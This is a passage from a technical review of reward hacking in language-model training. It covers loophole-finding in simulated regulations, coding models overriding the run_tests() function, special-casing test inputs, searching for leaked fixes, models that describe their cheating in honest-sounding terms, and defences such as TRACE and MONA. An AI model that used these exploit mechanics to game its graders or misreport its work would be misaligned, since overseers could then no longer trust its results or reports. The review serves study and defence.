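|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot sampling | 53.75% | 84.34% | – | – | – |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% | 2.58 | 2.78 | 1.93 |
| Evolution | 53.44% | 78.73% | 2.15 | 1.91 | 2.95 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 2.59 | 2.80 | 1.93 |

All the recall figures are multiples of 1/320, which is consistent with each of the 32 systems having ten amendments. If so, reinforcement learning found 196 of the 320 loopholes, one-shot sampling 172, evolution 171 and repeated prompting 137.

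Reinforcement learning lost this lead on the invented rules. In the realistic institutions, evolution found 52.39% of the planted loopholes and reinforcement learning found 51.95%. In the fantasy worlds, one-shot sampling found 60.60%, evolution 59.49% and reinforcement learning 52.10%. The choice of model also mattered. Four other models trained with the same reinforcement learning set-up on the historical rules recovered between 46% and 52% of the loopholes, less than evolution did with the main model.

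One strategy can match several amendments. On average, the first strategy that reinforcement learning found in each historical system matched 44% of the known loopholes. The researchers print one airline strategy that matches nine of the ten amendments. It combines hidden-city tickets with advice to take only carry-on luggage, compare fuel surcharges and keep frequent-flyer numbers off the booking. The strategy printed for repeated prompting covers only hidden-city ticketing and close variants. High recall can therefore come from including more tricks in each strategy, and the researchers acknowledge that their judge may give too much credit to broad strategies.

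Reinforcement learning mostly found strategies that the model could already produce. On the historical rules, the judge classed 13% of the strategies from reinforcement learning as independent of those from one-shot sampling, compared with 34% of those from evolution.

### Concrete exploits and narrow exploits

The specificity rating measures how precisely a strategy describes its mechanism. A strategy gets 1 if it only states a general intention, such as exploiting legal grey areas, 2 if it names a relevant rule, 3 if it also identifies the gap in that rule, and 4 if it also says what would make the plan fail and how to avoid that. Reinforcement learning averaged 2.59, which is between naming a rule and identifying its gap.

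Reinforcement learning is 0.44 points ahead of evolution but only 0.01 ahead of repeated prompting. Reinforcement learning and repeated prompting are just as close on feasibility and severity, and they found similar kinds of exploit. A language model sorted the strategies into ten categories, with some strategies able to fit more than one. Staying just inside a numerical threshold accounts for 50% of the labels for reinforcement learning and 51% for repeated prompting, and getting round a procedure accounts for about a quarter for each method.

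Technical circumvention makes up 32% of the labels for evolution and about 1% of those for the other two methods. The researchers attribute the combination of high severity and low feasibility to invented institutional details. A plan that relies on a non-existent software system can describe enormous damage, and such details may accumulate as a language model repeatedly rewrites a plan. On the historical rules, the difference in specificity seems to come from something in this evolutionary procedure, since updating the weights had almost no effect.

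The results with invented rules give more evidence that training has an effect. In the fantasy worlds, reinforcement learning scored 3.00 for specificity and repeated prompting scored 2.63. In the realistic institutions, the scores were 2.42 and 2.12. Training may help more where the model can't rely on what it has read about real regulations. The effect could also come from the particular loopholes that were planted, because the fantasy worlds reuse the structure of the realistic institutions and are not an independent sample.

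The feasibility ratings cover fewer strategies than the table suggests. They include only strategies that match no known amendment, and reinforcement learning produced just 29 of these on the historical rules. The researchers say most such strategies are legal behaviour that happens to score points. A feasibility rating of 2.80 is therefore weak evidence about whether the loophole strategies would work.

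A plan can also be concrete without being specific in the earlier sense of depending on one flaw. "Register each branch as a separate company to claim the grant several times" is concrete, but it works wherever a rule sets a limit per company. "Use the gap in clause 14" is specific because it depends on a single clause, even though it is vague about what to do.

Two other results come closer to measuring dependence on one flaw. The team rewrote 781 strategies from reinforcement learning as general templates and grouped them into 167 patterns, only 23 of which recurred across unrelated areas of regulation. But models trained only on the historical rules did well on the invented ones. The best checkpoint beat direct training on the invented rules by more than 15 percentage points of recall, although picking the best of several checkpoints exaggerates the gain. Training seems to have taught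 a general habit of looking for gaps, even though most of the patterns were specific to one area.

### Exploits under repeated patching

The researchers measured the depth of a loophole in two ways. The first was the smallest number of separate patches needed to close it, which was about the same for reinforcement learning and evolution. The second was how long a strategy survived over five rounds, with both methods' strategies facing the same growing set of patches. Strategies from reinforcement learning lasted markedly longer, while many evolved ones soon failed.

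An exploit that survives changes to the rules depends less on any one flaw. By this measure, the strategies from reinforcement learning were less specific than the evolved ones, even though they were more concrete. The evolved strategies' low feasibility could also explain this result. If an evolved strategy relies on an institution that doesn't exist, a patch may eliminate it without closing any real loophole.

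The team also extended training from 10 to 100 rounds on five sets of historical rules. New loopholes kept accumulating, reaching 65 for airline tickets and 64 for drug patents. Patches removed vague strategies first. Many patches addressed the visible way of earning points but not the mechanism behind it, so later strategies often kept the same mechanism and described it in language that complied with the patches. A reader would find these strategies harder to recognize as exploits.

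Many of the strategies also earned less. The best airline score came in round 0 and the best credit card score in round 1. By round 100, 17% of strategies passed in the airline system and none passed in the other four. A strategy that looks compliant but earns few points does not successfully exploit the patched reward, so the experiment is better evidence that patches change the wording of exploits than that patches make exploits stronger.

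Patching a grader can also expose new exploits even when the model's weights don't change. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) set one language model to cheat on computing tasks and another to patch the grader after each success. A solver then checked that legitimate solutions still passed. One task required a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed it by using fake software packages, running a dummy process, or replacing the display tool with a script that printed the three resolutions. Blocking any one of these exploits did not block the others.

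How well patching works depends heavily on the grader. Zhong and colleagues had a stronger model try publicly reported exploits against the patched graders. Its success rate fell from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, where all the tested tasks share one grader, but only from 50% to 39% on the more varied Terminal Bench. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), a single round of patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but when an agent attacked again, only four of the patches cut the overall hacking rate by more than half. Further rounds reduced hacking on four benchmarks with better-designed graders.

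A small average gap between exploits and honest answers can hide exploits that still work. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), repeated repairs to written grading rubrics cut an exploit's average lead over an honest answer from 0.43 to 0.01. But the exploit still scored at least as well as the honest answer on 67% of the tasks, down from 99.9%.

### Can a language model spot the loopholes?

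SocioHack directly tested detection in a single output by asking the model to review its own strategies from reinforcement learning. The model flagged 37% of the loopholes as exploits. It was reliable when a strategy used explicitly legal or ethical language, but it often missed procedural gaps. Refusals didn't help either, because the model often refused when asked outright for loopholes but almost never when asked for a high-scoring strategy. The 37% figure doesn't show whether reinforcement learning makes exploits harder to notice, because there is no matching self-review of the evolved strategies.

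All four methods produce strategies that a person can read, but reinforcement learning also changes the model's weights. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that people can inspect and undo changes to stored text, whereas weights are hard to interpret. Readable text can still hide an exploit. In a production system that Wahi describes, a prompt change raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

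A similar problem could affect SocioHack, because Gemini-3-flash simulates the institutions, matches strategies to amendments and rates their quality. Training on its scores could teach a model the kind of writing Gemini favors, though the specificity instructions warn the judge not to mistake long or polished writing for a concrete mechanism.

Human checks support parts of this set-up. In one sample of 100 pairs of strategies and amendments, the judge agreed with the human labels on 93. Half the pairs would agree by chance, so the chance-corrected agreement is 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Another reported check found only 0.55. Two annotators also examined 46 strategies from which the simulator had recorded actions, and both accepted its reading of 34.

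The researchers also tested whether the model could predict which of two plans the simulator would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, mostly because it tended to choose the first plan. They take this as evidence that the strategies do not simply exploit the simulator's preferences. This is weak evidence, because reinforcement learning can strengthen a phrase that wrongly raises the simulator's score even if the model cannot tell why the phrase works.

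One side experiment bears on Qiu and colleagues' suggestion that sampling tokens at random helps GRPO find exploits. The researchers varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, on three sets of historical rules with ten amendments each. Recall was 57% (17 of 30 loopholes) at a temperature of 0.3, 70% (21) at the usual 1.0 and 80% (24) at 1.5. A KL penalty made little difference, with recall between 67% and 73% at all five strengths. The temperature results fit the suggestion, though the sample is small. The level of credit was the same in every run.

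## Coding tasks graded by tests

SocioHack used a language model to award points. Programming tasks are graded more strictly, by running the program against unit tests that each check one input or requirement. The whole program, or the whole session that produced it, usually gets a single score, which can reinforce everything in the response, whether careful work or an exploit. Partial marks for passing some of the tests still apply to the whole response, and in a direct comparison they made little difference to reward hacking.

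### What a single score reinforces

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a harmless case. One task required default parameter values to work in both anonymous functions, `func (a = 1)`, and named ones, `func f(a = 1)`. The untrained model handled and tested only the anonymous form, so its program failed the hidden tests. The trained model started with the named example in the specification, then looked for cases that could disprove its interpretation. The grader did not score testing, but when the model tests the stated requirements, it catches more of its own errors and those attempts score higher within their group, so the advantage credits the testing along with the fix.

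Code that cheats its tests can earn credit in the same way. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a coding task with a deliberate flaw. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard LeetCode exercises, with 16 responses per exercise. A response earned 0.5 points for valid Python and 3 more for passing every test. A function called `run_tests()`, named in the prompt, evaluated each solution, but a response could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name.

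Exploits eventually outnumbered correct solutions in all ten training runs. The model was solving about 35% of the exercises when this happened, so an honest attempt in valid Python earned about 1.55 points on average, while a working override earned 3.5 every time. Some of the replacement functions did nothing, while others checked only the examples in the exercise or printed results without comparing them with the right answers.

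The exploit works on any exercise, but only if the grader lets a response redefine the test function. Wong and colleagues used eleven other names for that function when they measured hacking after training, so the exploit does not depend on the name `run_tests`. A programmer who reads the response can see the override.

### When removing the exploits is not enough

Wong and colleagues also removed every successful exploit from the training data, using perfect labels, but hacking still took over in four of ten runs. The filter removed responses that overrode the tests and failed the real ones, but kept those that overrode the tests and also solved the exercise. These received full reward, and training credited the override as well as the solution.

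The filter can create a correlation between overriding the tests and success. Suppose 8 of 16 responses contain an override, and 2 of those 8 are correct, as are 2 of the other 8. The filter removes the 6 incorrect responses with an override. Both remaining responses with an override earn full marks, compared with 2 of the 8 without one. Sequence-level credit then makes overrides more likely, even though they didn't cause the success.

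Exact token-level credit could avoid this problem when the override comes after the solution. A correct program would pass the tests anyway, so the override does not raise its chance of passing and gets no credit. Wong and colleagues did not train with token-level credit, so this remains a prediction.

### Special-casing and leaked answers

Altering the tests is one of several known exploits. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) also lists special-casing the test inputs and ending the program early with a signal that means success. Some of the overrides in Wong and colleagues' runs combined altering the tests with special-casing by storing answers to a few test cases and checking only those. Other exploits in test-driven programming take several steps to set up.

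Special-casing can be subtler when the grader measures speed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to speed up a program, in a task with known flaws. The model did an unusual amount of work outside the timed function and tailored some of its optimizations to the evaluation data. Like the kernels tuned for one input size, such a program may be correct even though part of its measured speed comes from fitting the test.

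Another exploit is to find the answer instead of working it out. Many coding tasks use a snapshot of a real software project from just before someone fixed a bug. Hidden tests fail on the snapshot and pass once the model fixes the bug. If the copy of the project also contains its later history, the model can look up the fix. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that models had found leaked solutions and copied a grader's answers. Gui also cites an analysis by Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, which found that one leading model recovered the existing fix in most of its successful attempts.

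A copied fix is hard to detect from the final program because the code is correct. It passes the hidden tests and would pass a second set too. Only the record of the model's commands shows that the fix was copied. If training rewards the attempt, sequence-level credit reinforces those commands as well as the code.

Gui tested whether models still look for a leaked fix when there is none. The 20 tasks came from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, three large open-source projects. Gui removed all later history, blocked the network and ran each model three times per task. Nearly every model searched for the fix. Some looked for later versions of the code, some searched the project's stored data for deleted versions, and some searched the rest of the disk.

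At least one model did this on 18 of the 20 tasks. The two exceptions, correcting an email address and adding a file-type label, were among the easiest. Claude Opus 4.8's behavior fell into only one of Gui's categories, when it inspected installed packages while repairing a build. Gui regards this as ordinary engineering.

Gui concludes that the models learned this shortcut from training tasks that leaked their answers. All the models had the same tools and instructions, so the differences between them probably come from training. But Gui did not observe that training, and a model that knows how programmers store old versions of code could think of the search by itself. In SocioHack, a model with frozen weights also found many loopholes.

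### How often models cheat on coding tasks

Published rates mostly measure task gaming, not what happened during training. One way to measure task gaming is to set problems with no honest solution, so that any pass must come from cheating. Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview included such a test, and *Reward Hacking*, a summary of that report, gives the rates. peralice used honeypots, which are tasks with a planted opportunity to cheat. The table shows how often the models cheated, with and without an addition to the prompt.

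| Model | Task | Original prompt | With addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | impossible coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | impossible coding problems | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | one honeypot | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | one honeypot | 34% | 7% |

The addition discouraged cheating on the impossible problems, but for the honeypot it only stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's large drop suggests that a low rate in a recognizable test may not carry over to ordinary work.

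Cheating rates also vary greatly between tasks. Across peralice's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%, though peralice calls the results very tentative. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

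A reviewer can also miss cheating by trusting a model's description of its work. At first, peralice mistook some of the flagged attempts for grader errors because Fable 5.2's description of its solutions sounded honest. But the numbers in the code differed from those in the description by enough to change what the solutions did.

None of these figures isolates the effect of credit assignment, because the models differ in size, data and training, and the tests apply no training reward.

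### Full marks or partial marks

Under an all-or-nothing score, a program that passes nine of ten tests earns no more than one that passes none. In an appendix, Wong and colleagues compare this rule with partial marks, which replace the 3 points for a correct program with

$$r_{\text{correct}} = 3 \times \frac{\text{tests passed}}{\text{total tests}} .$$

A valid program that passes seven of ten tests earns 2.1 points, plus the usual 0.5. This reward is dense only in that it gives partial credit. Each response still gets a single score, so the tokens that caused the three failures get the same advantage as the rest. The experiment therefore changes the reward but not the level at which credit is assigned.

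Hacking took over slightly later with partial marks, but the difference was not statistically significant. The delay came after the first exploit, which did not appear any later. At the end, hacking was at about the same level, and the models trained with partial marks solved slightly more exercises.

Wong and colleagues link the delay to a lower average advantage for the first 50 exploits in each run under partial marks. They think the advantage was lower because partial marks raise the average reward, so an exploit with full marks exceeds that average by less.

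A higher average is not enough by itself, however, because their version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. Consider a group of 16 valid programs in which one overrides the tests and the other 15 are honest but incorrect. The exploit's advantage depends on how the honest programs score:

| Marks | Tests passed by the 15 honest programs | Exploit's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | any number short of all | +3.87 |
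| Partial | all pass 40% | +3.87 |
| Partial | five pass none, five pass 40%, five pass 80% | +1.62 |

The honest programs pass 40% of the tests on average in both rows with partial marks, but the exploit's advantage falls only when the honest programs' scores differ. In the last row, each program that passes 80% of the tests gets an advantage of +1.04, compared with −0.26 under all-or-nothing marks. Partial marks can therefore both reduce the advantage of the first exploits and reinforce honest progress.

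Partial marks do not remove the incentive to hack, because the override still earns full marks and an incomplete program does not. This fits the result that partial marks slowed the takeover a little without preventing it.

Easier exercises had a larger effect. Wong and colleagues kept the all-or-nothing score but used easier exercises, which raised the model's starting success rate from 20% to 49%. Six of ten runs then ended in hacking instead of all ten, and hacking began 70 steps later on average. Doubling training from 400 to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier exercises had not just delayed the hacking. Honest programs that pass every test get the same score as the exploit, so if seven honest programs and one that uses the exploit pass in a group of 16, the exploit's advantage is only +1.

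The comparison of marking schemes is narrow because an override passes every test at once. Partial marks could matter more for exploits that gain one test at a time, such as the earlier program that special-cases three of ten tests. In this setup, partial marks would give that program 0.9 points for the three tests, so training could reinforce the special-casing and build on it. Wong and colleagues did not report separate results for this kind of exploit.

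Two runs with partial marks failed in another way, with responses suddenly growing until all of them hit the length limit. One of these runs had no loophole to exploit. Wong and colleagues include such collapses in their count of hacking runs, but the overlong responses earned low rewards, so this report does not treat them as exploits.

### Detecting exploits by reasoning effort

Some exploits leave no suspicious line in the answer. For example, a model can copy a leaked solution and write a plausible derivation before it. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models often did not mention cheating in their written reasoning, though it tested them on cybersecurity tasks, not unit tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates from 7.8% to 14.1% for five models, each with 475 runs. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the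 Chain of Thought*, rewarding only the final output can also change what the written reasoning reveals.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes TRACE, a detector that measures how early in its reasoning a model could already earn the reward, without relying on the model to admit anything. The method assumes that an exploit usually takes less work than the real task.

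1. Cut the written reasoning of a response at several points.
2. At each cut, make the model give its final answer immediately.
3. Score that answer with the training grader, including its flaws. For code, the score is the share of tests passed, or 1 if the program triggers a planted flaw in the grader.
4. Plot the score against the share of the reasoning that the model had before the cut, and measure the area under the curve.

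Suppose an honest model can pass the tests only after 80% of its reasoning. Its score is 0 up to that point and 1 afterwards, so the area under its score curve is 0.2. A model that copies a leaked solution might pass after 10%, for an area of 0.9. TRACE flags a response if its area exceeds the average for the same model before training.

Cutting the reasoning short can expose the use of a leaked answer even when the reasoning looks honest, because the model can give that answer early in a long derivation. In one mathematics example, the model derived a wrong result and then switched to the leaked answer, as if correcting itself. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the model gave the leaked answer long before the apparent correction.

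To test TRACE, Wang and colleagues planted flaws in the training tasks. In mathematics, they either disguised the correct answer as a problem number or had the grader accept any negative number. In coding, they either put a solution in the prompt and told the model not to use it and to admit it if it did, or had the grader accept any program containing the word `else`. They trained the models mainly with RLOO, which is similar to GRPO and also gives each response one score. TRACE scores rose in the same way with GRPO.

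They labelled responses by changing the flaw, and used these labels to judge the detectors. For leaked answers, they gave the model a wrong answer instead and checked whether it failed. For flawed graders, they scored the responses again with a correct grader. The same kind of check measures an exploit's specificity.

The baseline was a larger language model that read the reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. It had 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for code. The comparison uses the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged responses that really were exploits with the share of exploits that the detector caught. A perfect detector scores 1. These are the approximate results for a model with three billion parameters, trained on tasks with leaked answers and tested on tasks with and without them:

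| Task | TRACE | Language model reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | nearly 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Code | 0.6 | below 0.1 |

In their main comparisons, Wang and colleagues report gains of over 65% in mathematics and over 30% in code. TRACE also worked when only part of the mathematics data had a flaw, with F1 scores above 0.8 once hacking appeared. A detector with an F1 score of 0.6 is still far from reliable. It could, for example, miss 40% of the exploits, while 40% of the programs it flagged were honest.

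Reading the reasoning worked better when the exploit took some effort. If the leaked answer was "3×3+3" instead of "12", the model had to do the arithmetic and tended to write it down, so the larger model could detect it. Aggregate statistics did not help in these experiments because response length and KL divergence followed similar paths in hacking and honest runs, unlike in the run where responses shrank to "Solution".

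TRACE can also help locate an unknown flaw. Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two groups by area and asked a language model what distinguished them. It identified the leaked problem numbers, but failed to do so when they grouped the responses by the verdicts of the model that read the reasoning.

TRACE works by truncating a model's written reasoning, so it could not have analysed Wong and colleagues' runs, which used none. The smallest model in Wang and colleagues' coding experiment also stopped reasoning when it learned to exploit the word `else`. TRACE can wrongly flag honest responses if training teaches a model to keep writing after it has found the answer. If the model already cheats before training, the threshold will be too high and TRACE will miss exploits.

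TRACE may also miss exploits that take more work than the ones in these experiments. Gui's models typically tried to solve the problem first and searched for a leaked fix when they got stuck. If such a search succeeds only near the end of a long attempt, the reward becomes available late, as it does in honest work.

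## Process supervision as a safeguard

Process supervision scores the steps of an attempt, so it can withhold reward from faulty reasoning that ends in a right answer. This is the best argument for assigning credit more finely. But the strongest evidence that process supervision prevents reward hacking comes from an experiment that limited how far back a later reward could be credited, without dividing credit among smaller units.

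### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on grade-school word problems. They measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model gets wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose written reasoning contains at least one mistake, which a reward for final answers cannot detect. Human raters judged the reasoning on 200 problems per model.

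One model started from a prompt with five worked examples and trained only on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Another imitated solutions written by people. At test time, each model generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether the final answer will be right, while a process reward model learns from human judgements of each step.

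| Training | Choice among solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers | outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then outcome reward model | outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
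| Human solutions, then process reward model | process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, the two models got almost the same share of answers wrong. But out of every 100 problems, the model trained on final answers solved about 15 with faulty reasoning, compared with 9 for the model that imitated people. The raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The trace error of the model trained on final answers was 7.9% if both raters had to object and 31.7% if one objection was enough. For the model that imitated people, the corresponding figures were 4.8% and 18.0%.

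Trace error also includes mistakes that are hardly exploits. In one example, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly calculates six masks a day, writes "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day", and doubles the number to get 12 for two days. The sentence makes no sense, but the arithmetic is right, so a reward for final answers did not penalize the mistake.

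The last two rows come closest to comparing levels of credit assignment. With the outcome reward model, Uesato and colleagues picked the best of 96 complete solutions. With the process reward model, they picked the best of 96 candidates for each step before moving on to the next. They then trained the policy to imitate the selections. The resulting trace errors were close, at 3.4% and 3.8%.

A likely reason is that the outcome reward model had learned to judge the reasoning. Its training labels recorded whether the final answer was right, but its predictions matched those labels only 77% of the time and matched the human labels for steps 85% of the time. Trace error fell when the score depended on the reasoning, even if a single score covered the whole solution.

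### Ranking solutions is a mild test

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of reward model on harder problems from mathematics competitions. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the process reward model learned to predict these labels. It scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. The highest-scoring of up to 1,860 solutions per problem was correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems.

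The researchers also compared the methods on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

These two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison in which only the labels differed. A large process reward model supplied the labels instead of humans. Labelling each step gave better results than labelling whole solutions right or wrong, at every training set size. Among the whole-solution labels, those from the large reward model worked better than those from an answer checker, which accepts solutions with faulty reasoning if the answer is right.

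In all these tests, the reward models ranked finished solutions from a model that never trained on their scores. Suppose that one solution in a million contains a phrase that fools the process reward model. The chance that the phrase appears among the 1,860 solutions to a given problem is about 0.2%, and if it does, it spoils only that problem's result. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, would make the phrase more likely on later problems.

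The labelling process did test the reward model somewhat, because Lightman and colleagues had people label solutions that its current version rated highly despite a wrong final answer. They estimate that these labels were 2.6 times as useful as labels for randomly chosen solutions. But the solutions came from a model that wasn't trained against the reward model. In the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) find the advantage of process reward models less clear when policies are trained against them, which later sections cover.

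### MONA and the later reward

Uesato and colleagues also argued that process feedback could remove a reason to tamper with the grader. An assistant rewarded for a user's overall satisfaction can gain by nudging the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the user rates each action separately, and later ratings do not count towards earlier actions, the nudge no longer earns extra reward.

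Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a training method on this idea, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits step $i$ with its own reward and every later one, up to the last step $T$:

$$G_i = r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T .$$

MONA credits the step with

$$M_i = r_i^{I} + r_i^{A} .$$

Here $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the attempt. The overseer can be a person, a written rule or another model, but it has to judge the step without seeing the outcome. The policy can still learn to plan ahead if the overseer can recognize the value of each step in the plan.

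Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward. Multi-step hacking needs at least two steps, neither of which would be enough alone. Often the first step sets up the exploit but brings little or no immediate reward, and a later step earns the reward.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the step that completes the exploit is part of $G_i$ for the set-up step, so training reinforces both. Under MONA, the set-up step gets only its own score. This works if the set-up looks no better to the overseer than an honest step, even if the overseer doesn't recognize the exploit. Preparations for an exploit often look odd or pointless to someone who doesn't know their purpose.

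### Weak tests and easy programs

In the paper's main programming experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. A fixed copy of the same model marked each test for validity and correctness, but its instructions did not mention coverage. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 points per character. The marks for the tests had a tenth of the weight of this reward. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement during training.

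The set-up step for the exploit is to write correct but trivial tests. The pay-off step is to write a program that passes them without solving the problem. Suppose one attempt has ten varied tests that get an average mark of 0.9, and a program of 100 characters that passes seven of them. Another attempt repeats one easy test ten times for an average mark of 0.8, and its program of 40 characters passes every time. Leaving out the small formatting terms and taking $\gamma = 1$, the credit is:

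| Attempt | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Ordinary credit for tests | MONA credit for tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied tests | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Repeated easy test | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

These marks are invented, but the weights come from the experiment. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the easy tests by 0.41 points because they make the program's reward much higher. MONA favours the varied tests by 0.01 points. The program gets the same credit under both methods, so MONA still reinforces a bad program if the tests are weak.

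Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, using identical rewards. The MONA models earned less training reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests, where the other models did badly.

The exploit developed gradually. After 300 to 400 updates, both models wrote better programs than at the start, but the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was already writing narrower tests. One problem was to write a function that capitalizes the first and last letter of every word in a string. The tests from ordinary reinforcement learning used only single words or empty strings as inputs, while the MONA model's tests included whole sentences, single letters and a string of spaces.

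After about 500 updates, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. This exploit is more general, because a constant can pass a repeated test on almost any problem, while returning the input works only if some input is its own correct answer.

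The problem also became easier to see once the model wrote ten identical tests. Its earlier single-word tests looked like slightly careless work, and their narrowness stood out only in comparison with the MONA model's tests. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that this narrowing may have been a first sign of reward hacking, before the training curves clearly showed any.

Both methods produced some attempts with easy tests during training, so MONA did not avoid the exploit simply by never trying it. In a separate experiment in a small grid world, the researchers started MONA from a policy that always exploited the reward, and training removed the behaviour.

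### Shorter span or finer credit

Both methods in the programming experiment gave separate rewards for the tests and the program. They differed in the span of credit, which is how far back a later reward is passed. In a discussion of the accompanying blog post, also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's team calls the decision not to pass rewards back in time a "semi-orthogonal axis" to process-based feedback. Training can score every step and still pass later rewards back to earlier steps.

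| Training signal | Separate credit for the tests | Program's reward reaches the tests |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole attempt | no | yes |
| Chance of success after each step | yes | yes |
| Step rewards added up to the end | yes | yes |
| MONA | yes | no |

Finer credit with a long span can make a multi-step exploit easier to learn. The method of Kazemnejad and colleagues credits each step with the change it makes to the chance of success. Suppose a model passes its own tests 60% of the time on average, 50% of the time after writing varied tests, and every time after repeating an easy one. Writing varied tests then gets a credit of −0.1, and repeating an easy test gets +0.4. These credits are accurate, and the largest in the attempt goes to repeating the easy test, the step that sets up the exploit.

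Removing later rewards from the formula does not shorten the span if the step's own score contains them. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this in another environment, where a model could pass hidden information to itself between steps. When they let a frozen model finish each attempt and used the result as the approval for the first step, the reward hacking came back. The same problem would affect the token-level training of Manvi and colleagues at $\lambda = 0$, because their value model learns to predict the outcome reward, so the reward still reaches earlier tokens through the predictions.

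The span can also be short when credit is coarse. In the programming experiment, the tests and the program could each be up to 4,096 tokens long, and MONA does not require credit to be divided within either.

The distinction also helps explain why step-by-step selection made so little difference for Uesato and colleagues. They used a process reward model to select each step by its own score, so the span was short, and an outcome reward model to select complete solutions. As they point out, faulty steps in a word problem rarely help a model reach the right answer, so a shorter span had little to prevent.

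MONA changes the training objective but not the grader. The two invented attempts above have the same total reward under both methods, but MONA does not train the policy to maximize that total.

### Exploits that fit into one step

MONA does not prevent exploits that fit into one step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that special-cased every test. Careful tests do not stop this, because the model sees them before it writes the program.

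The length penalty removed the incentive to use this exploit. A line such as `if A == [3, 1, 2]: return [1, 2, 3]` has 35 characters, so the penalty for ten of them is 0.70 points, compared with less than 0.10 for a complete program that calls Python's sorting function. The penalty would have had the same effect without MONA. Farquhar and colleagues think that under ordinary reinforcement learning it also strengthened the incentive to choose tests that an even shorter program could pass.

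The designer decides what counts as a single step. In the experiment by Wong and colleagues, the model could define its own `run_tests()` function in a response and receive the reward immediately. If the whole response is one step, the function definition and the resulting reward fall within that step, so MONA would reinforce the definition. Splitting the response into smaller steps could separate the two, but the overseer would then have to judge unfinished code.

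Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step exploits are easier to deal with than multi-step ones, because a single step offers fewer ways to interfere with the grader and cannot first move the task into a situation that people don't understand. They advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. This practical argument weakens as models become able to do more in one step. Flattery is also a single-step exploit, and people who rate chatbot replies have often rewarded it.

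### How much depends on the overseer

The programming result also depends on the model that graded the tests. In a 2025 interview, Filan's *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, the interviewer asks why MONA would avoid trivial tests. Such tests are correct, so a grader that checks only correctness should give them full marks.

The marking instructions strengthen this objection. A test earns 1 point if its input is valid and its expected output is correct, and 0.3 if only one of these holds. Ten varied tests with two wrong expected outputs would average 0.86, while one safe test repeated ten times would average 1. Under these rules, MONA should slightly favor the repeated test, contrary to the marks assumed in the worked example.

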